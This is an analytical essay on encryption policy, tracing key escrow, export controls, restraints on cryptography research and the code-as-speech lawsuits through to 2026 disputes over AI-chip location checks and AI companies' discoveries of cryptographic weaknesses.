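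The group expected key recovery to lower security because it creates a second route to the message, outside the user's control. A store of many people's keys is also worth far more to a thief, or to someone bribing an employee, than any single key. Two computers that agree on a key for one conversation can normally delete it afterwards, so that nobody can unlock an old recording, but a recovery system has to keep that key or a way to rebuild it. The group expected the costs to come mostly from scale. Thousands of products would have to work with thousands of key-holding agents, who would have to check requests from police forces around the world within a couple of hours without being fooled by a forgery. The group called this "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field".

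The panel was hardly neutral, as several members, including Diffie, Rivest and Schneier, had signed a public letter against Clipper in 1994. Its forecast was never fully tested because nobody built a system on the scale it described. Its reasoning also depends on the specification, since a scheme with fewer keys, fewer agents and no two-hour deadline would have the same weaknesses in a milder form.

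The United States also needed other governments' support, because foreign products without key recovery would undercut the plan. In early 1997 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, to endorse key escrow. The OECD's guidelines did not give Washington the endorsement it wanted, but they left each country free to allow lawful access to keys. Kehl and colleagues describe the result as a statement against key escrow, which is a little too strong. Later that year the European Commission rejected key recovery because it would threaten privacy and economic growth and probably would not work.

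### The wiretap law that passed

While Clipper was failing, the FBI got much of what it wanted for ordinary telephone calls. Carriers were replacing analogue equipment with digital, and the bureau feared it would no longer be able to tap lines. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required carriers to preserve that ability. After pressure from privacy groups, Congress added that a carrier need not decrypt a customer's call unless it had supplied the encryption and could still undo it, so carriers were free to offer encryption they could not break.

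CALEA burdened a fairly small number of companies that operated inside the country and already ran the equipment involved. They had no foreign customers to lose, and callers who wanted privacy from the government could still encrypt. That compromise made the law passable but did not solve the FBI's encryption problem. The security objection also applied to CALEA. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

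### Britain's orders to Apple

British law lets the government order a company to maintain the ability to help investigators, which CALEA ruled out. The order, called a "technical capability notice", can be secret. The government served one on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud account on the user's own devices. Because Apple never has the keys, it cannot read the contents even if a court orders it to. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the notice demanded that Apple retain the ability to access the contents of accounts. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead.

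The government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, to challenge the narrower order, according to Constantin (2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two other claimants, filed a separate complaint in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

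For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed it, ruling that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its contents are still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November, users outside the UK could still turn the feature on.

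American export rules had given foreigners the weaker edition of a product. Britain's order left its own residents with the weaker one.

### Location checks in AI chips

American legislators now want to require a built-in control on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

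On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last legislator whose approval was needed. The Act was then close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The best source for the details is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June, though the final text may differ. It gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule. Exporters could comply through inspections at the buyer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for, or electronic location checks. The department could also keep a record of where each chip is and who is using it.

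In an electronic check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there, however good the connection, and a smuggler can only lengthen that delay. The weak point is the signing key, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

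The bill offers exporters a bargain like that of the 1990s. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original bill, suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries. Under the June text, the department would recommend such changes. The text also allows a waiver if the checks burden American companies unduly and enough foreign chips are available. Officials could ignore foreign availability when they controlled encryption exports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's costs at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra staff. It does not count the checks as a mandate on exporters because nobody is entitled to a licence, the same reasoning that made key recovery "voluntary".

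In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its own tracking software, as Faisal reports. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for honest customers, although catching a smuggler who wants to remove the software is much harder than tracking a customer who cooperates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has conceded to senators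 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

### Where the comparison with Clipper holds

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, cited Clipper in August 2025 when he argued against backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The comparison fits kill switches well. Anyone who stole or forged the shut-off command could stop every chip that accepted it, so the 1997 warnings about insiders and valuable targets apply almost unchanged. A stolen escrow key exposes conversations, but a stolen shut-off command could do more immediate damage by halting a data centre in the middle of its work. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It prohibits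 neither, and it directs the department to study further ways of preventing unauthorised use.

The main privacy objection to escrow mostly doesn't apply to location checks, because they reveal where a chip is without exposing the data it processes. A thief who copied the department's records would learn where the world's AI data centres are, which is serious but much less so than the theft of a store of keys to private calls. Location checks would also be a smaller task than the system the 1997 group feared, since they would involve only a few chip designers and one department, and nobody would need an answer within two hours.

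Leahy's objection applies least to chips. A criminal who distrusted Clipper could use free encryption software, but a smuggler cannot download an advanced chip and has to defeat the check on the chips they have. Blaze's result is still a warning. Owners have plenty of time to take a chip apart, and if one finds a way around the software, others can use it on thousands of chips. The June text at least requires the department to estimate the cost of circumvention on that scale.

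Foreign buyers have almost the same reasons to distrust chips with location checks as they had to distrust encryption that gave the American government access to keys. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American legislators had called for chip tracking. Buyers abroad can't easily confirm that a location check does nothing else, just as nobody could inspect the Skipjack algorithm without the government's permission. Publishing the design of the check and letting customers test it would help.

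Even a perfect location check would miss one of the problems that worry Congress. Chinese developers reportedly use advanced American chips over the internet, in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as Scott told the hearing in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Those chips would pass the check because they would be in their licensed locations.

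## Restraints on research and on publishing code

Export licences and key escrow were controls on products. Before either dispute, the NSA had tried to restrain the research that made those products possible. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the NSA until the 1970s, and the most advanced methods were classified. Then professors with no duty of secrecy began to publish their own methods, and the agency had no clear legal means of stopping them.

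### Warnings and secrecy orders

In 1975 NSA officials warned the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that only the NSA could legally fund work on cryptography. The foundation looked for such a law and found none.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as a private citizen to warn that papers at its coming conference might break export law. The regulations covered technical data about listed items as well as the items themselves, so officials could treat a talk in the United States as an export if foreigners might attend. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, had planned to let two students present work they had done with him. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman gave the talks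 himself that October, and he was not prosecuted.

Meyer's letter also worried the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented RSA, the first practical version of the two-key system that Diffie and Hellman had proposed. *Scientific American* described RSA that August and offered a copy of the technical report to readers who sent a stamped envelope. Thousands did, many of them from abroad. The university held the copies back until its lawyers were satisfied, then mailed them.

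The government had a stronger power over inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency advises that disclosure would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government or taken its money. In 1978 the office served such orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, for a cipher device, and on Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, for a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his work. After protests from his university and in the press, officials lifted both orders within months.

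In a memorandum of May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser that the arms-export regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. No court had tested this advice, and the State Department kept the regulations.

Diffie and Landau write that the government wanted the kind of power it claimed over atomic secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person works it out alone. In 1979 officials used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had relied on public sources. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but it became useless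 and ended when a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the law. Diffie and Landau consider it a virtual certainty that the government would have lost. That seems too confident, since the government had won the only ruling on the injunction.

### Inman's case for restraint

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the same month that Meyer wrote his letter. Earlier directors had avoided the press, but Inman gave an interview to the journal *Science* in 1978 and set out the agency's position in a public speech in January 1979. He argued that open publication could damage the United States because foreign governments might use it to replace ciphers that the NSA could break, and might use articles on code-breaking to read American messages. He said he was concerned that the government had too little power over private cryptography, whereas outsiders feared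 it had too much.

Inman could not give a convincing example without revealing what he wanted to protect, so academics had to take his word that the danger was real. They also had a strong argument for open research, because businesses and private citizens needed good ciphers, and the only way to gain confidence in a cipher is to have many capable people try to break it and fail.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. Its members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. According to Diffie and Landau, the agency hoped the group would recommend legal restraints on research and publication. The group instead recommended a two-year experiment with voluntary review.

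Under the plan, an author would send the NSA a manuscript before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection to a passage as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee. The NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser the other three. The author was free to publish regardless of the committee's advice. Davida still dissented, arguing that restraint would harm the public and that the NSA had not shown any need for it.

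### What became of voluntary review

The National Research Council dates the start of the scheme to 1980, although the study group's report came out in February 1981. The experiment was meant to last two years but was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the council found no sign of a long-term chilling effect on academic research.

The scheme did little harm, but it is much harder to tell whether it did any good. An author whose result would have alarmed the agency had the most reason not to submit it. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, wrote a paper for Xerox on fast ciphers. Xerox showed it to the NSA and agreed to the agency's request not to publish it. But a copy had already gone to an outside reviewer, and it reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner. He posted it on the internet, and the agency could do nothing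 more.

Secrecy orders also remained a risk. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a method that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had devised for proving identity without revealing a secret. They had already presented the work at conferences in several countries. Taken literally, the order required them to warn everyone who had heard about the method. The office withdrew the order within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

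The NSA also sought influence through funding. When Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant in 1980, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund the field, so researchers still had a source of support other than the NSA.

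In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested extending voluntary review to other fields, including computing and lasers, and warned scientists that an angry public might otherwise demand something harsher. But a National Academy of Sciences panel found that year that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology enough to harm security, and it recommended limits on secrecy clauses in research contracts. By this time, Diffie and Landau write, officials had realised that they could still control the deployment of cryptography even if they could not control research, and export licensing became their main tool.

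### PGP and the printed book

Software made research harder to separate from deployment. A computer can translate source code into a working program in seconds, so publishing a cipher's code both explains the cipher and lets readers use it.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann gave the program to friends, one of whom posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. Export licences are written for an exporter sending a shipment to a customer, and all three were hard to identify here. Customs agents began an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors in San Jose took the matter to a grand jury. If convicted of exporting arms without a licence, Zimmermann could have gone to prison. In January 1996 the prosecutors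 closed the case without bringing charges or giving an explanation.

In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau suggest this helps explain why prosecutors dropped the case, because a trial would have raised the question of why exporting the code was a crime on disk but lawful on paper. That is plausible, but prosecutors also faced the simpler difficulty of proving that Zimmermann had wilfully exported a program that somebody else had put on the network.

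Others then made a routine of exporting code as printed books. For version 5.0, in 1997, PGP's publishers printed the code in volumes totaling thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a legal international edition. The work reportedly took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours, but only one group had to do it, and everyone else could download the result. The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 exempted printed code from export controls, although officials reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan.

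### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three lawsuits tested whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allowed the government to treat code this way. The courts had to decide whether source code counts as speech and how closely to examine a rule that restricts it. A "prior restraint", which requires permission before a person may speak, is the hardest kind of restriction to defend. The Supreme Court has long required licensing schemes for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and quick access to a judge, and encryption licensing was weak on all three. Officials hoped the courts would apply an easier test, which covers rules that aim at conduct and limit speech only as a side effect. Such a rule survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

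Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers. In March 1994 the department told him that it had no jurisdiction over the book, so anyone abroad could buy it and type in the code. He then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and in May the department ruled that the disk was a munition. It reasoned that each cipher on the disk had its own file, ready for a programmer to use.

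Karn sued, and in *Karn v. Department of State* (March 1996) a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the Munitions List. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was protected speech, but applied the test that is easier for the government to meet, and upheld the rule. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional issue, because the Commerce Department had just taken over control of encryption exports. The rule of January 2000 removed the obstacle to exporting the disk, so there was nothing left for a court to decide and the case ended as moot.

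As a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised Snuffle, a method that turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function reduces a message to a short fingerprint. Bernstein wanted to point out that the export rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which could do nearly the same job. In 1992 the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she ruled the same of the Commerce Department's version.

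A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* on 6 May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, appeals within the department had no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to a judge. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and did not make all software speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way of making a computer do something, so exporting it was usually conduct rather than speech.

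This is the opinion people usually have in mind when they say that "code is speech", but it has no legal force. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then issued the January 2000 rule, and the larger panel never decided the case. Bernstein went back to the trial court to challenge the remaining controls. The government gave assurances that it would not enforce them against work like his, and in October 2003 Judge Patel dismissed the case, without a final ruling on the merits, because Bernstein faced no concrete threat.

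Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post some encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence to post the same chapter online, because it contained working code. A trial judge ruled for the government in July 1998, finding that source code is mostly functional and only occasionally expressive. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said that the test easier for the government to meet was the right one, and that national security could outweigh the speaker's interest. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new export rules, and no court decided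 whether they met the test.

| Case | What the officials restricted | Most important ruling on speech | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | A disk with code from a book they had left alone | Trial court, 1996: the rule is valid even if code is speech | Sent back on appeal, then moot |
| Bernstein | Online publication of a student's cipher | Appeals panel, 1999: licensing is an unlawful prior restraint | Opinion withdrawn, case dismissed in 2003 |
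| Junger | Programs on a professor's website | Appeals court, 2000: source code is speech, but the easier test applies | The holding stands, with no ruling on the new rules |

The claim that source code is speech therefore has decent support. The Second Circuit, in New York, also accepted it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. But the court upheld an order forbidding a website to post the program, because of what the program did when run. The stronger claim, that the government cannot require a licence to publish code, rests on a withdrawn opinion and on trial rulings that do not bind other courts. In all three export cases, the government changed the rules before an appeals court could settle that issue.

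### The AI discoveries of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer public-key methods are designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break the older ones.

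Officials have not named the weakened systems, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some informed guesses. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers from the NSA's guidance that the most common elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic curves underlie a modern form of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, and much of the Web depends on them. Valsorda thinks RSA might be safe for a while. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been in a government or company briefing, advised people to assume that anything using either method is affected.

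An attack can remain impractical even after a serious weakness is found. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a discovery cut this to 2¹⁰⁰. That would reduce the number of steps by a factor of 268 million, but the attack would still take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, more than ten thousand times the number of operations in California's threshold for a frontier model. Engineers would want to replace the curve anyway, because attacks tend to improve.

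In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. They said that the weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause in research, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

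*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, relied on two unnamed sources and described both the pause and a set of possible rules.

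| Source | Account of a pause |
|---|---|
| The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* | OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography |
| *The New York Times* | OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No pause announced |
| VandeHei | The administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all did |
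| Reuters, in Geo News | All three companies paused, Google in November and Anthropic since October |

The disagreement is mainly about who stopped and how completely. On 30 November, Anthropic published new findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, which seems at odds with a halt in October. But it could have finished the research earlier, or the halt might have covered only certain problems. The companies' statement also does not rule out a pause, which they may have chosen not to mention. Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the statement.

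The rules the NSA is considering would be much stricter than the voluntary review of 1981. According to Reuters' sources, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA might see any significant finding first, and companies might have to limit what their customers can do with commercial models. The agency has shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

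### Whether to slow the research

The most immediate argument for restraint is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Spies cannot steal an attack from a company that has not developed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported the government's right to decide how this research proceeds, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue".

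Defenders also need time. Browsers, banks and governments have to replace the old encryption methods in a vast number of systems, many of which have to change together. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years over their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will probably take longer. An attack published before the work is finished could expose all the systems still using the old methods at once. Waiting does not protect messages that have already been recorded, because new encryption cannot protect them. The NSA warns that adversaries already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

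Keeping an attack secret has worked before. When the government prepared the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, the NSA suggested changes that appear to have strengthened it against a technique called differential cryptanalysis. IBM's designers had found the technique by 1974 and kept quiet about it, and academics did not publish it until 1990. The public got a stronger cipher without learning why it was stronger. But few people outside government were looking for such attacks in those years.

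Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of the case for secrecy. She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and respond (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became as strong as it is through decades of open research and hostile testing, and that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though that interest does not obviously favour either side.

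Hostile testing matters most for the post-quantum methods that will replace current encryption. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that had reached the fourth round of the US government's selection process. Their attack took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE was not widely used, so the damage was small. If the best AI systems stop looking for such flaws just as everyone moves to new methods, people might find a similar flaw only after the move.

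The discoveries may also be hard to contain. By the companies' own account, two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign companies to continue any research that Americans give up: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for code-breaking, Chinese laboratories would reach the same point well before most organisations had replaced their systems.

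Goldwasser's distinction seems right. Keeping the details of a working attack secret for a fixed period helps defenders and hinders them little. A general halt to research protects against theft, but it also delays finding out what needs replacing. Such a halt would be easier to defend if it were short, covered only the systems already known to be weak, and left people free to test the new standards.

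### Three companies in place of scattered academics

In 1977 the NSA faced researchers at many universities, who needed little more than pencils and modest computers. It could not watch them all, and any of them could refuse its requests with little consequence. In 2026 a few American companies own the strongest models and the largest computers for running them, so officials can reach most of the relevant research by talking to three firms. Officials have this advantage only while discovery requires a frontier model. The finished result may be a few pages of mathematics, which anyone could copy and spread as easily as Merkle's paper.

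The companies also have more to lose by refusing than the professors, who could ignore the voluntary scheme and still publish. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that ignores a government request might therefore worry about its next release, even if no official makes a threat.

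Most of the academics in the 1970s were building encryption, so restraint would have kept protection from the public. The AI companies found ways to weaken encryption, and publishing those methods would leave the public less protected until replacements are in place. Inman's argument is therefore stronger now than when he made it. Building and breaking encryption were never fully separate, however. Hellman and Diffie also published an estimate in 1977 of what it would cost to break the Data Encryption Standard, and designers test ciphers with the same skills used to attack them.

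The NSA has had a conflict of interest in both periods because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In the 1970s it had a reason to prefer weaker public ciphers. If it had a right to see new attacks first, it would have a reason to delay fixes while it used the attacks against foreign targets. In December it urged operators to replace their systems quickly, which suggests that its defensive side prevailed this time. A rule that set a deadline for disclosure would give outsiders more assurance than trusting the agency's judgement.

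If the government turned its requests into rules, the lawsuits of the 1990s would only partly help the companies. A rule requiring them to show findings to the NSA before publishing would resemble the licensing that Bernstein challenged, especially if it set no deadline for the NSA's review and didn't provide for judicial review. A limit on running a model to search for weaknesses looks more like a restriction on conduct, which neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* addressed.

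Clearances would also divide researchers by nationality. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. Davida did not face that restriction in 1978. Limits on commercial models would also affect independent cryptographers who use those models to check their designs and who had no part in the talks with the NSA.

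## What the encryption controls achieved and what they cost

An export limit keeps strong encryption from a foreign buyer only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere. According to Schneier's *International Cryptography* (1999), American officials first argued that no encryption products existed outside the United States. When several studies found hundreds, officials argued that the products were no good.

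### What foreign buyers could get

In June 1999 a team at George Washington University reported 805 foreign products with encryption, from 35 countries (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). They started with an older survey that had found 656 products by December 1997, and in three weeks they found 149 more by asking for tips on newsgroups and mailing lists, going through trade magazines and searching the Web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the authors worked for Network Associates, a security-software company. These ties are more reason for care with the conclusions than with the count, because an appendix lists the products and anybody could check them.

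At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used a cipher with a longer key than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. American companies could export 56-bit products by then, so many of the 805 may have offered a foreign buyer nothing extra, though a buyer needed only one good product. The researchers thought foreign and American products were about equal in quality on average, based partly on examples that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded. The government's search for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard gives more independent evidence of the quality of foreign work. Ten of the fifteen designs the government received came from abroad, and it eventually chose a foreign one.

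*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise seventeen years later, when governments were again considering mandatory access to encrypted data.

| | Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | Schneier and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Update of a survey begun in 1993, with requests for tips and Web searches | Tips from readers of a blog and newsletter, then online lists, app stores and code repositories |
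| Foreign products | 805 | 546 |
| American products | Not updated (963 in 1997) | 304 |
| British products | 139 | 54 |
| German products | 104 | 112 |
| Foreign suppliers | 512 | 374 |

Both teams describe their totals as incomplete. Very few products appear in both surveys, and the foreign total fell by a third even though the United States dropped most of its controls between the two surveys. Schneier and colleagues attribute the fall to the internet, which lets people download a product from any country, so fewer products are needed worldwide. The number of products therefore depends heavily on how people buy software, which makes it a poor measure of what the controls did.

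The 1999 survey does not show that the controls "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world", as Schneier and colleagues write, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Neither team counted users, either. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers could not judge how strong a product really was, and sometimes bought a foreign one because it was labelled as stronger. Strong encryption was available abroad to people who looked for it, but most people were still using American software.

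### Forecasts of lost sales

The best-known estimate came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, in 1998. According to Kehl and colleagues, the institute forecast that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives the range as $37 billion to $96 billion. Neither source mentions a sponsor when giving the figure.

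The lower range comes to between $7 billion and $19 billion a year. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) quotes a mid-1990s *Business Week* estimate that electronic commerce could add $10 billion to $20 billion to American GDP by 2002. Lost sales and GDP are different measures, but it would be surprising if one set of export rules cost nearly as much as all online commerce was worth. Other forecasters at the time expected more than $1 trillion of online trade within a few years, so nobody had a firm basis for such numbers.

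The institute's five-year forecast can't be checked against actual losses, because the government dropped most of the limits less than two years in. Licensing records don't show the size of any loss either. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says that the bureau, which was the Commerce Department's licensing office, refused only nine encryption applications in fiscal year 2000, worth about $3 million. Companies had little reason to apply for a licence they expected to be refused, so this figure leaves out most of any loss.

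The evidence of losses in particular markets is better. In 1998 an advisory committee to the president described Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It came to hold half of the European market, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American suppliers had lost much more than encryption sales. Other foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised customers no "political" limits on key length, and JCP, a British firm, told its customers about the 56-hour search that had broken a 56-bit key.

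The government's demand for key recovery also did damage. The committee reported that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that every American product had a back door. Some American companies, including Sun and RSA, bought expertise abroad and kept it there, where they could sell strong encryption under looser rules.

The United States kept its lead in electronic commerce as a whole, although the committee had feared that Brokat's success foreshadowed the loss of that lead. Kehl and colleagues count eBay, PayPal and Amazon among the giants of the internet economy, and they date the start of all three to the five years after Clipper failed, when the controls were still in force. American security vendors lost business because of the controls, but the largest forecasts of those losses look exaggerated.

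### Weaker encryption at home

Diffie and Landau argue that the rules had much of their effect inside the United States, because many companies would not pay for a second, stronger edition for the home market. They could not easily add strong encryption to a finished product, because security works well only when engineers design it together with the features it protects. So they sold Americans the weak product or one with no encryption.

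The government's own 1996 study gives this some support. In it, the Commerce Department and the NSA conceded that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software, a point neither agency had reason to exaggerate. Reinhold goes further and blames the controls for poor security at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which had shut down its classified computer network after allegations that secrets had been stolen. He argues that the laboratories used commercial operating systems, and that software companies left strong security out of those systems because it would have made them hard to export. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that any company would otherwise have built the features Los Alamos needed.

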